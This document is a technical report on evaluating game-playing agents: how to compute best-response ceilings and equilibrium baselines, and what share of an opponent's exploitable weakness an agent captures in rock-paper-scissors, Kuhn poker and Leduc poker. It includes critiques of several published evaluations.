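# Measuring how much of the available exploitation an AI agent captures

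## Equilibrium play, best responses and what a weak opponent offers

In game theory and artificial intelligence, exploiting an opponent means winning more from that opponent's mistakes than safe play would. For example, a poker player can exploit a habitual bluffer by calling more often. An artificial agent's gains from exploitation are generally hard to judge because nobody knows how much there was to gain. Evaluators can address this by supplying a scripted opponent that follows a fixed rule known to them but not to the agent. They can then calculate the most that any player could win from that opponent and compare the agent's winnings with that amount. Researchers have done this mainly with rock-paper-scissors and very small versions of poker.

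### A bot that plays too much scissors

Both games are two-player and zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a round gains 1, the loser loses 1, and both get 0 for a tie. A player who always makes the same choice follows a pure strategy, while one who chooses at random with set probabilities follows a mixed strategy.

R226bot plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, with each round independent of the last. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) includes it among 43 programs from old programming competitions. An agent playing against it has three pure strategies to choose from.

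| The agent always plays | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 |
| Paper | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Scissors | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |

A mixed strategy earns the weighted average of these figures. If the agent plays rock with probability *r* and paper with probability *p*, it earns 0.4 × (*r* − *p*) a round, which is largest when it always plays rock. Always playing rock is therefore the best response to this bot, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. Its payoff of 0.4 a round, or 400 points over a match of 1,000 rounds, is the ceiling on what the agent can earn on average. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some pure strategy is always a best response to a fixed opponent, and randomising helps only against an opponent who might adapt.

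Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, at random, earns 0 on average against this bot and every other opponent, because each move the opponent can make wins, ties and loses equally often against it. No player can guarantee more, since the other side can also play uniformly and hold the average to 0. The game value, the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other does, is therefore 0. John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has such a value. An equilibrium strategy is one that guarantees it. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone.

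In two-player zero-sum games, this guarantee gives equilibrium play a solid justification that it lacks in most other games. But Ganzfried and Sun (2016) point out in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that a rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent has chosen rock a thousand times in a row should play paper more than a third of the time. Equilibrium play, which picks each move a third of the time, still earns 0 on average against that opponent.

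### The prize and the risk

An agent's exploitability is the average amount a best-responding opponent wins from it per round, which is 0.4 for the scissors-heavy bot. An agent that wins this 0.4 by always playing rock has a higher exploitability of 1, because an opponent who notices can play paper and win 1 from it every round.

In this report, the prize is the opponent's weakness, and exposure is the agent's own exploitability, meaning how much a best-responding adversary would win from the agent beyond the game value. Always playing rock has an exposure of 1, the largest possible in this game, and uniform play has an exposure of 0. An agent that plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors earns 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.1 a round from the bot. Its exposure is 0.25, because an adversary who always plays paper would win 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round from it.

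Published definitions of exploitability do not always separate the opponent's weakness from the agent's own. Lanctot and colleagues define exploitability for a single agent, as the amount by which a best-responding opponent, its "nemesis", beats it. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) defines it for a pair of strategies, as the sum of what each player could win by best-responding to the other. That sum is a sensible measure of how far a pair is from equilibrium, but it combines the two weaknesses into one number. For an always-rock agent facing the scissors-heavy bot, the sum is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, where 0.4 is the most the agent could win from the bot and 1 is the most an opponent could win from the agent.

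Being exploited is a practical risk. In tests by Lanctot and colleagues, a player that always chose rock lost 610 points on average in 1,000-round matches against the whole population of 43 bots. An agent can also expose itself while trying to exploit an opponent, because it sees only a sample of the opponent's moves. Ganzfried and Sun list several ways in which its picture of the opponent may be wrong: the sample may have been unlucky, the opponent may have changed, or the opponent may have played badly at first as bait.

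### Kuhn poker and the information set

In rock-paper-scissors, the only hidden information is the other player's simultaneous choice. Poker adds private cards, and the smallest version in common use is Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) gives the rules. The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays unseen. The first player either bets one more chip or passes.

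- After a bet, the second player calls by matching it, or folds and gives up the pot.
- After a pass, the second player may pass too, and the players then show their cards. The second player may also bet, in which case the first player must call or fold.

When the cards are shown, the higher card wins the pot. The winner of a hand takes one chip from the loser if no bet was called, and two chips if one was.

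A player who holds the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent holds the Jack or the King, so the player must act the same way in both situations, or randomise with the same probabilities. A group of situations that a player cannot tell apart is called an information set. In poker, everything the player can see identifies the information set. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) lists this as the betting so far, the public cards and the player's own private cards. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets, one for each of the three possible cards in each of two betting situations. A complete strategy gives the probability of each action at every information set.

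Best responses must also respect information sets. The best responder may know the opponent's full strategy but cannot see the opponent's card, so it has to weigh the cards the opponent might hold. Schauenberg (2006), in *Opponent Modelling and Search in Poker*, works through a case in which the first player holds the Queen and both players pass. If the second player's strategy means they hold the Jack in 80% of such hands and the King in 20%, showing the cards is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 chips to the first player. With a different strategy, it could be worth anything from −1 to +1.

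The equilibrium strategies of Kuhn poker are known exactly. The second player has only one, which is to bet a Jack a third of the time after a pass, call a bet with a Queen a third of the time, and always bet or call with a King. The first player has one for each number *k* between 0 and 1, which is to bet a King with probability *k* and a Jack with probability *k*/3, never open with a bet on a Queen, and call with the Queen with probability (1 + *k*)/3 if the second player bets. The game value for the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand, because acting first is a disadvantage. Hoehn and colleagues observe that the first player can come out ahead in the long run only if the second player errs and the first leaves equilibrium to profit from the error.

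Suppose a timid second player never bets a Jack and always folds a Queen to a bet, but plays the King correctly. The next table compares the simplest equilibrium strategy (*k* = 0) with a best response, which bets every Jack and King, passes with the Queen, and folds it if the second player bets.

| First player's card, second player's card | Equilibrium payoff | Best-response payoff |
|---|---|---|
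| Jack, Queen | −1 | +1 |
| Jack, King | −1 | −2 |
| Queen, Jack | +1 | +1 |
| Queen, King | −4/3 | −1 |
| King, Jack | +1 | +1 |
| King, Queen | +1 | +1 |
| Average over the six deals | −1/18 | +1/6 |

Most of the difference comes from bluffing with the Jack, which loses an extra chip to a King but wins the pot from a Queen. The rest comes from folding the Queen to a bet, since a bet from this opponent always means a King. Together these changes are worth 2/9 of a chip per hand. The equilibrium player gains none of this and still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to an opponent who never bluffs. The best response is risky here too, because a second player who switched to betting every Jack and calling with every Queen would win half a chip per hand from it, 4/9 more than the game value.

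Schauenberg writes that equilibrium strategies do not punish exploitable play, however obvious it is. This is true of rock-paper-scissors, but in poker some mistakes lose money even against an equilibrium strategy. Suppose the second player follows the equilibrium except for folding a King to any bet. The equilibrium strategy with *k* = 1 bets a third of its Jacks, so it now wins some pots it would have lost, and its average rises from −1/18 to +1/9. The strategy with *k* = 0 still earns −1/18, because it never opens with a bet and so the opponent never gets to make the mistake. An equilibrium strategy earns at least the game value on average, but two equilibrium strategies can earn different amounts against the same weak opponent.

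### Leduc hold'em

Kuhn poker has a single round of betting and no shared cards. In a 2005 paper, Southey and colleagues introduced Leduc hold'em to keep more of real poker's strategy in a game that a computer can still solve. The deck has six cards, in two suits and three ranks. Each player puts in one chip and receives one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one public card and the players bet again. Raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two raises per round. According to *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), a player whose private card matches the public card wins. Otherwise the higher rank wins, and equal ranks split the pot.

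The public card can strengthen or weaken a hand halfway through, and a player has to revise any guess about the other's card once it appears. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes Leduc as a standard benchmark both for game-solving algorithms and for poker research on large language models. Leduc is useful to an evaluator because it is small. Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has on the order of 10^18 states, and Southey and colleagues note that even calculating a best response is difficult at that scale. For Leduc, they had the exact equilibrium and could compute a best response to any fixed opponent.

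### Why a win rate is not enough

An agent that averages +0.1 a round against the scissors-heavy bot captures a quarter of the available gain. Against a bot that plays 30% rock, 30% paper and 40% scissors, the same +0.1 is all of the available gain, since always playing rock earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round. The win rate is identical in the two cases. In Kuhn poker, the win rate can even make a good result look poor, because a first player who only breaks even against the timid opponent does better than equilibrium play would. These cases are the reason for measuring an agent's captured share, the fraction of the possible gain that it takes.

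Programmers met this problem in competition in the late 1990s and 2000s. At the University of Alberta, the poker programs Loki and Poki used information about their opponents to improve their estimates of a hand's strength, and reached an intermediate standard. Darse Billings, also at Alberta, announced a rock-paper-scissors contest for programs in 1999 and refused entries that played uniformly at random. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) told entrants that such programs were bound to finish mid-table because they could not exploit the weaker ones. He called their play "optimal" and contrasted it with "maximal" play, which takes a risk to attack an opponent's weaknesses. The field included deliberately exploitable "dummy bots", later described in Billings (2000), to give maximal players something to attack. Poker research meanwhile moved towards equilibrium with PsOpti,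 which played an approximate equilibrium strategy for two-player Texas hold'em. According to Schauenberg, it held its own against world-class opponents for quite a while, but once they learned to beat it, it could not recover because its strategy was fixed. Vexbot, an Alberta program that modelled its opponents, won the poker gold medal at the 2003 Computer Olympiad, according to ICGA's *Results Computer Olympiad*. Southey and colleagues tested their own learning programs on Leduc in 200-hand matches against randomly generated fixed opponents, and plotted two reference players on the same graph. One played the best response to each opponent, which showed the most that anyone could have won. The other played the equilibrium strategy and made no attempt to exploit its opponents.

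## The share of the available gain that is captured

Southey and colleagues' two reference players can serve as the ends of a scale, and an agent's position on it is its captured share:

captured share = (agent's payoff − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is the payoff that counts as no exploitation. The available gain is the ceiling minus the baseline, and it is the denominator of the share. All of these are expected payoffs per round or per hand against a single opponent.

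Against the scissors-heavy bot, the ceiling is 0.4 and the baseline is 0. Always playing rock captures a share of 1. Uniform play and always playing scissors both capture a share of 0, although always playing scissors loses every round to an opponent who always plays rock. A share of 0 therefore means that the agent gained nothing over the baseline, but its play may still have been unsafe. Always playing paper loses 0.4 a round, which gives a share of −1. A negative share means that the agent earned less than the baseline. A share above 1 is impossible in expectation, so it points to a lucky sample or a miscalculated ceiling.

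Some papers divide the agent's payoff by the ceiling without subtracting a baseline. This measure, the ceiling fraction (or BR-fraction), equals the captured share when the baseline is zero.

The baseline could be zero, the game value or what the equilibrium strategy actually earns. All three are 0 in rock-paper-scissors, so the choice doesn't matter there, but in poker they can be three different numbers.

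### Zero and the game value

Hoehn and colleagues tested learning programs from the first seat in Kuhn poker, using the game value of −1/18 and zero as benchmarks. A program that did better than −1/18 was exploiting its opponent, and one that did better than 0 could come out ahead over a long match.

The gap matters because the sums at stake are small. The standard opponent calls a bet with a Queen 17% of the time and bets a Jack after a pass 20% of the time. The equilibrium frequency is a third for both. The best response earns about 0.048 a hand against this opponent. A program that breaks even has a ceiling fraction of 0, which looks like failure. Measured from the game value of −0.056, however, it has gained 0.056 of an available 0.104, a captured share of 0.53.

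The ceiling fraction is even more misleading when the second player makes no mistakes, because the first player's ceiling is then −1/18. An agent that loses 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice what it needs to lose, has a ceiling fraction of 2. This happens because the fraction changes when a constant is added to every payoff, which is the effect of a bad seat. The captured share doesn't change as long as the baseline is adjusted for the seat.

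Alternating seats removes the problem. The second player's game value is +1/18, so the average over the two seats is zero, and the game value and zero are then the same baseline. When an agent plays from only one seat, there is little reason to prefer zero unless the goal is to measure profit.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses the game value as its baseline. It defines the best-response gain as the ceiling minus the game value and reports an agent's "gain over the Nash floor". Against one Leduc opponent with a strong bias spread over many decisions, a strategy hedged between equilibrium and full exploitation captured 46% of the best-response gain.

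### What an equilibrium player earns anyway

An equilibrium strategy can earn more than this floor without adapting, as the example of the King-folding player showed. The main difficulty in choosing a baseline is deciding whether to count that extra income as exploitation, and figures in one recent paper show how much this decision matters.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent of that name to use a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. They tested it against hand-written opponents, with seven from training and seven new ones in Kuhn poker, and eight from training and twelve new ones in Leduc poker. For each opponent, they give the ceiling and the payoff of an equilibrium strategy, averaged over the two seats. These are the seven Kuhn opponents from training, with the equilibrium player's fraction of the ceiling calculated from the two published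 numbers.

| Opponent | How it plays | Equilibrium payoff | Ceiling | Equilibrium player's ceiling fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlwaysBetQueens | Bets or calls with every Queen, never bets a King | 0.166 | 0.217 | 0.76 |
| AlwaysBet | Bets or calls with every card | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| Calling Station | Calls with every Queen and many Jacks | 0.096 | 0.375 | 0.26 |
| Folder | Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 | 0.14 |
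| AlwaysBetJacks | Bets every Jack, never bets a King | 0.036 | 0.417 | 0.09 |
| Maniac | Bets every Jack, calls with every Queen | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Nit | Bets and calls only with a King | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

Murgoci and colleagues write that a ceiling fraction of 1.0 means reaching the ceiling, 0.5 means realising half of the available exploit, and "0 means baseline play". This description is correct for Maniac and Nit. It is far off for AlwaysBetQueens, because a player who follows the equilibrium and ignores the opponent already scores 0.76.

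AlwaysBetQueens puts in a second chip with every Queen and loses it whenever the other player holds the King. An equilibrium strategy wins that chip just by playing its Kings properly. The best response earns about 0.05 more, and about two-thirds of that comes from betting with Queens, which works because this opponent folds a King to a bet 40% of the time.

Maniac and Nit err differently, by bluffing with the Jack and calling with the Queen at the wrong frequencies. They never make dominated moves (moves for which some alternative is always at least as good), such as folding a King or calling with a Jack. Hoehn and colleagues note that an equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker earns exactly the game value against opponents who avoid dominated moves. All of the available gain therefore has to come from leaving equilibrium, and all three baselines give the same result.

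An agent that earns 0.19 a hand against AlwaysBetQueens has a captured share of 0.88 (0.19/0.217) if the baseline is the game value, which is 0 after averaging over seats. If the baseline is the equilibrium payoff, its share is a little under half, because it has gained 0.024 of an available 0.051.

If *F* is the agent's ceiling fraction and *q* is the equilibrium player's, the captured share above the equilibrium payoff is (*F* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). The two scales are identical when *q* is 0. When *q* is 0.76, ceiling fractions below 0.76 become negative, and those from 0.76 to 1 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

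Converting a ceiling fraction to a captured share above equilibrium can change the sign of a result. Murgoci and colleagues also trained an agent in the style of AlphaHoldem, an earlier poker program, only by playing it against versions of itself. It earned about 0.03 a hand from the seven Kuhn opponents in the table, whose ceilings average 0.406, so its ceiling fraction is 0.07. The equilibrium strategy averages 0.079 against the same seven, so the agent's captured share above equilibrium is about −0.15. The paper's reward graphs show the equilibrium average as a dashed line, and its appendix explains that an agent below the line is doing worse than a player who never adapts. Its normalised graphs divide by the ceiling alone, so they don't show whether an agent is below equilibrium.

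*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measures gain as the difference between the payoffs of its Leduc poker agent and an equilibrium player on identical deals. Against a mild "over-caller", an opponent that calls too often, the agent lost 0.165 big blinds a hand (the big blind is poker's standard betting unit) while the equilibrium player won 0.006, so the gain was −0.171. Gains were negative against four of the twelve weak opponents, and two of these results were clearly outside the margin of error. Against one of the four, a loose and aggressive player, the agent still won 0.008 big blinds a hand, so its payoff alone would not have shown that it did worse than the equilibrium player.

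### Which equilibrium strategy?

Kuhn poker has no single equilibrium payoff to subtract, although subtracting the equilibrium payoff looks like the fairest choice. Murgoci and colleagues index the first player's equilibrium strategies by α, the probability of opening with a bet when holding a Jack. α ranges from 0 to 1/3 and is a third of the *k* used earlier.

Folder, the opponent who always passes and always folds, makes this easy to work out. Suppose the equilibrium player acts first.

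- With a Jack, it bets with probability α and wins 1 because Folder folds. Otherwise both pass and the Jack loses 1. The average is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1.
- With a Queen, it passes, and the cards are shown. It beats a Jack and loses to a King, for an average of 0.
- With a King, it wins 1 whether it bets or passes.

The three cards are equally likely, so the average is (2α − 1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2α/3. In the second seat, the equilibrium player bets a Jack a third of the time, earning 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. It earns 0 with a Queen and 1 with a King, so its average in that seat is 2/9. Averaged over the two seats, the equilibrium player earns 1/9 + α/3. This is 0.11 when α is 0 and 0.22 when α is 1/3, so the most aggressive equilibrium strategy earns twice as much from Folder as the most passive one.

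The text of *AlphaExploitem* gives α = 1/3 for its evaluations, but its table of equilibrium payoffs fits α = 0.1. In the table, the equilibrium player earns 0.0667 from Folder in the first seat. That payoff is 2α/3, which equals 0.0667 only when α is 0.1. The payoffs against the other six training opponents also fit α = 0.1. The payoffs below are recalculated for different values of α, and the last column shows the share captured by the agent that earns 0.19 against AlwaysBetQueens.

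| α | Equilibrium payoff against Folder | Against AlwaysBetQueens | Average over the seven opponents | Captured share of an agent earning 0.19 against AlwaysBetQueens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.172 | 0.072 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.166 | 0.079 | 0.48 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.150 | 0.095 | 0.60 |

If α is 1/3, the dashed line for these opponents should be at 0.095 instead of the published 0.079. The change makes little difference to the full agent, which earned 0.38. It matters for the same agent with its record of earlier hands hidden, which earned 0.09, just above the published line but just below 0.095.

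The two middle columns also move in opposite directions, because bluffing with a Jack wins money from Folder but loses it to AlwaysBetQueens, which calls with every Queen. So no single value of α gives the best equilibrium strategy against every opponent.

Kuhn poker is a slightly unlucky example because it has many solutions. Kuhn found this remarkable in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, since games with only one solution are so common, and he showed that it depends on the stakes. If the bet is smaller than the ante (the chip each player puts in at the start), each player has only one optimal strategy. The problem also arises in other games. In *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý (2014) measured the spread between the best and worst equilibrium strategies in a version of Leduc, in the card game Goofspiel and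 in randomly generated games. The opponents were unfinished strategies from game-solving algorithms and a model of human error in which larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. They found a significant spread in most settings, but none in random games where neither player could observe the other's moves.

Their method would suit an evaluator well. It first finds the game's value, then searches all the strategies that guarantee that value for the ones that earn the most and the least against the given opponent. These two payoffs bound the equilibrium payoff, and an evaluator can report the captured share at both bounds.

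An evaluator who wants a single number needs a rule for picking one equilibrium. Game theorists have proposed many such rules, called refinements, mostly by asking which equilibrium strategies still work well when players occasionally make mistakes. Čermák and colleagues found that the refinements they tried performed about equally well and usually close to the best equilibrium strategy. They recommend the simplest, which selects the equilibrium strategy that earns the most against an opponent who acts at random. In Kuhn poker this gives α = 1/3, because the first player's earnings against a random opponent rise steadily from 1/18 to 1/6 as α increases. The *AlphaExploitem* text uses the same value. But α = 1/3 is also the worst equilibrium strategy against AlwaysBetQueens, so a good general rule can still give a poor baseline for a particular opponent.

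Refinements also don't always leave just one strategy. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) describes a simplified poker game in which the older refinements all retain a continuum of equilibria. The paper's own refinement picks a unique equilibrium in that game, but it uses the move the opponent has just made to do so. A baseline player that follows this refinement already responds to the opponent's visible errors, so an evaluator would have to decide whether those responses count as exploitation.

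### Small denominators and wrong ceilings

The captured share is a ratio, so it becomes unreliable when there is little to win. Pro2, one of the unseen Kuhn opponents, plays almost exactly the equilibrium, and its ceiling is only 0.001. Murgoci and colleagues leave it out of their normalised results because noise would outweigh the effect of the agent's skill.

Estimates of the captured share are very noisy when the available gain is small. In every hand of Kuhn poker, one player wins one or two chips from the other, so against a near-equilibrium opponent the standard deviation of a single hand is at least about 1 chip. After 10,000 hands, the standard error of the average is at least about 0.01. If the available gain is 0.001 chips per hand, dividing by it gives a standard error of at least about 10 in the captured share, which is meant to run from 0 to 1.

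Subtracting the equilibrium payoff makes the denominators smaller still. Against AlwaysBetQueens, the same standard error of 0.01 becomes about 0.05 in the share when the baseline is the game value, and about 0.2 when it is the equilibrium payoff. The agent earning 0.19 would then have a share of about 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 0.4, which is too wide to be of much use. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 again would take about 16 times as many hands. Playing both players on the same deals, as Caen and colleagues did, recovers some of the lost precision.

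Evaluators can reasonably drop the hardest cases, but they should set the cut-off before seeing the results and still report the raw payoff. An agent that loses heavily to Pro2 has a defect, and leaving Pro2 out of the ratio would hide it.

The denominator can also be wrong. Another unseen opponent alternates between Maniac and Folder every 50 hands. Its published ceiling is 0.333, the best-response payoff against a single strategy made by averaging the two probability tables. A player who followed the switches would earn 0.25 half the time and 1.00 the other half, or 0.625 on average, for a ceiling fraction of almost 1.9. The published equilibrium payoff is correctly calculated as the average of the payoffs against Maniac and Folder, so the baseline and the ceiling refer to different opponents.

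### Averaging over several opponents

Evaluators usually test an agent on a set of opponents and want one score. They can average the captured shares across opponents, or they can divide the agent's total gain by the total available gain. The second method gives a weighted average of the shares, with each opponent weighted by the gain available from it. When gains are measured from the game value, Folder alone accounts for 35% of the weight in the Kuhn training set.

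The two methods can give very different results. For each of its twelve weak opponents, *StratFormer* lists the agent's gain over equilibrium play and the opponent's exploitability. The equilibrium player's payoffs were all within 0.05 of zero, so exploitability is a reasonable estimate of the available gain. Dividing the total gain by the total exploitability gives 0.23, while averaging the twelve separate ratios gives about 0.08.

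Most of the difference comes from one opponent. The agent gained 0.821 against the stronger of two hyper-aggressive players, which had an exploitability of 1.26. That is about 65% of the gain available from that player, and nearly two-thirds of the agent's total gain over all twelve opponents. The agent did worse than equilibrium play against several mild opponents, where a small loss in chips is large as a share of the available gain. It would be accurate to say either that the agent captures 23% of the available gain or that it captures 8% from a typical opponent, but readers would get quite different impressions from the two figures.

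Murgoci and colleagues saw the same pattern in Kuhn poker. During training, their agent's average winnings from unseen opponents stayed flat while its average ceiling fraction rose steadily. They call the flat curve misleading and attribute it to the choice of unit, since a small gain in chips against an opponent with a low ceiling barely moves the average in chips but can be a large fraction of that ceiling. This arithmetic is right, but they also conclude that the hidden improvements are against the most exploitable opponents. That seems backwards, because winnings from those opponents dominate the average in chips.

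The rising curve isn't necessarily the true one either, because an agent's average ceiling fraction can rise while its total winnings stay the same. Two of the unseen opponents have ceilings of 0.066 and 0.439. If an agent learns to win 0.033 more from the first and 0.033 less from the second, its total winnings don't change, but its average ceiling fraction across the two rises by 0.21. Whether the agent has improved depends on which opponents it will meet, and neither curve shows that. Only the results for each opponent, which the paper provides, show what changed.

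Shares are most useful for comparing two sets of opponents with different ceilings. The next table shows *AlphaExploitem*'s average payoff divided by the average ceiling, first without a baseline and then with the published equilibrium payoff subtracted.

| Opponents | Agent's payoff | Equilibrium payoff | Average ceiling | Ceiling fraction | Captured share above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
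| Kuhn, met in training | 0.38 | 0.079 | 0.406 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Kuhn, unseen | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Leduc, met in training | 1.10 | 0.407 | 1.525 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Leduc, unseen | 1.16 | 0.535 | 1.920 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

In Leduc, the agent won slightly more from unseen opponents than from those it trained on, but the unseen opponents were weaker players with more to lose, and the agent captured a noticeably smaller share of the available gain. The paper takes the closeness of the two winnings as a sign that what the agent learned carries over. Some of it clearly does, since a captured share of 0.45 is well above zero. The share drops much more steeply in Kuhn poker, where correcting the switching opponent's ceiling would lower it from 0.37 to about 0.30.

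### Choosing a baseline

Zero is the right baseline for asking whether an agent makes money, which is a sensible question for a poker bot that plays for stakes. But unless the agent alternates seats, its winnings reflect both its skill and any advantage or disadvantage of its seat.

The game value is the better default baseline for measuring how much of an opponent's weakness an agent has turned into profit. It is a single number that doesn't depend on the opponent or on which equilibrium strategy is used. Evaluators also measure exposure from the game value, so they can compare an agent's gain and risk in the same units. However, a player that ignores the opponent can still score well, as the equilibrium player does against AlwaysBetQueens.

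The equilibrium payoff is the natural comparison for judging whether adapting was worthwhile, since it is what a sound player would have earned by ignoring the opponent. The evaluator has to name the equilibrium strategy and, ideally, give the range of payoffs that all equilibrium strategies would earn against this opponent. An agent that earns more than the top of that range must have left equilibrium play, whereas an agent inside the range may only have had a fortunate choice of α.

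Evaluators don't need to agree on one formula if they publish the agent's payoff, the ceiling and the equilibrium payoff for each opponent and each seat. Anyone can then compute whichever share they need and catch a mistaken α.

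## Computing the ceiling and estimating the agent's payoff

The ceiling depends only on the opponent's rule, so an evaluator can compute it without running the agent. The result is exact in small games but only a lower bound in large ones. The evaluator usually has to estimate the agent's payoff by averaging over many rounds of play, which leaves some noise. Errors in either number carry over into the captured share.

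### Bots that react to recent moves

Against a fixed mixed strategy, the evaluator calculates the average payoff of each pure strategy and takes the largest, which was 0.4 against the scissors-heavy bot. This shortcut fails when the opponent reacts to the agent.

CopyBot, another of the 43 programs Lanctot and colleagues tested, plays whatever beats the agent's previous move. An agent that always plays the same move therefore loses every round after the first. An agent that draws each move independently, playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, earns an average of *rp* + *ps* + *sr* − (*r*² + *p*² + *s*²) a round, which is never more than 0. But a player who knows CopyBot's rule can predict its moves and win every round.

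The evaluator can find the true ceiling by treating the match as a Markov decision process, which is defined by a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the payoff and next state that result from each action. For CopyBot, the state is the agent's last move.

| Agent's last move | CopyBot plays | Agent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Scissors | Rock | Paper |
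| Paper | Scissors | Rock |

The best reply becomes the next state, so the agent cycles through rock, scissors and paper and wins every round after the first. In general, a move affects both the current payoff and what the bot does next, so the evaluator works backwards from the end of the match. Let *V*ₙ(*s*) be the most an agent can expect from the last *n* rounds if its previous move was *s*:

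*V*ₙ(*s*) = the largest value, over the agent's moves *a*, of [payoff of *a* against the bot's reply to *s*] + *V*ₙ₋₁(*a*)

Every state is worth 1 with one round left, 2 with two rounds left, and so on. The agent never has to give up a point now to reach a better state, although it might against other bots.

The method also works for bots that react to their own last move. SwitchBot never repeats a move and picks evenly between the other two. After it plays rock, its next move is paper or scissors, so scissors wins half the time and ties the other half, for an average of 0.5. Switchalot repeats its last move 12% of the time and plays each of the others 44% of the time, so the same reply earns 0.44 − 0.12 = 0.32. The next table compares these ceilings over a 1,000-round match with the most that any of the 43 programs won from each bot.

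| Bot | Calculated ceiling | Best result by another program |
|---|---|---|
| Scissors-heavy bot | 400 | 399.8 |
| Switchalot | about 320 | 315.6 |
| SwitchBot | about 500 | 497.2 |
| CopyBot | about 999 | 997.0 |

### Learned ceilings for the 43 bots

The number of states grows quickly with the bot's memory. Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors can play out in about 3.5 billion ways, and many of the competition programs use the whole history of the match. Lanctot and colleagues therefore trained programs to exploit each bot. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each move is worth after each recent history, and IMPALA, which trains a neural network. They ran each algorithm four times per bot, once each with the last 1, 3, 5 and 10 rounds as input, and continued for millions of matches until the results levelled off. They took the best of the eight results as the bot's estimated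 ceiling. These estimates range from 4.8 to 1,000 points a match and average 420.3.

Lanctot and colleagues also tried an estimate that takes much less computation, the most that any program already in the population wins from the bot. It averages 316.1 points, or 75.2% of the learned figure, and for most bots it is between 50% and 100% of that figure. The simple bots in the table above are all close to 100%, so most of the shortfall must come from more complicated programs, whose weaknesses no other entrant was built to find. They mainly use this estimate from then on, which is reasonable for ranking players, but it would be a poor denominator for a captured share. An agent that took 90% of the learned ceiling from a bot with an average shortfall would appear to capture 0.90/0.752, or about 1.2 times the available winnings.

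Learned ceilings can also come out too high. One of the 43 bots plays uniformly at random, so no opponent can beat it on average, yet the lowest learned ceiling is 4.8. Picking the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones. Lanctot and colleagues give this as one reason for a similar positive figure for a uniform agent. Their other reason is that computers' random-number generators are deterministic. An evaluator can remove the bias from luck by choosing the best exploiter on one set of matches and measuring its winnings on a fresh set.

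### A full pass over a poker game

In poker, the evaluator also works backwards, but has to account for the cards the opponent might hold. Hoehn and colleagues' standard opponent in Kuhn poker, for example, calls a bet with a Queen 17% of the time and bets a Jack after a pass 20% of the time, but otherwise plays correctly.

Suppose the agent acts first with a Queen and passes, and the opponent bets. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. The opponent bets every King but only a fifth of its Jacks, so the probability of a Jack is now 0.2/(0.2 + 1) = 1/6. Calling has an expected payoff of 2 × 1/6 − 2 × 5/6 = −4/3, while folding has a payoff of −1, so the best response is to fold.

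The evaluator can now go back one step and calculate the value of passing with the Queen. Against a King, the agent passes and then folds, losing 1. Against a Jack, it wins 1 when the opponent passes (80%) and loses 1 when the opponent bluffs (20%), for an average of 0.6. Passing is therefore worth (−1 + 0.6)/2 = −0.2. The same steps give the other values.

| Agent's card | Value of betting | Value of passing |
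|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.755 | −1 |
| Queen | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| King | +1.085 | +1.1 |

The best response bets the Jack and passes with the other two cards. Its average payoff is (−0.755 − 0.2 + 1.1)/3 = 0.048, the ceiling quoted earlier for this opponent. It passes with the King because the opponent bluffs with a Jack slightly more often than it calls with a Queen.

An evaluator who chooses the best action separately for each hidden card, instead of once for the whole information set, will get a ceiling that is too high.

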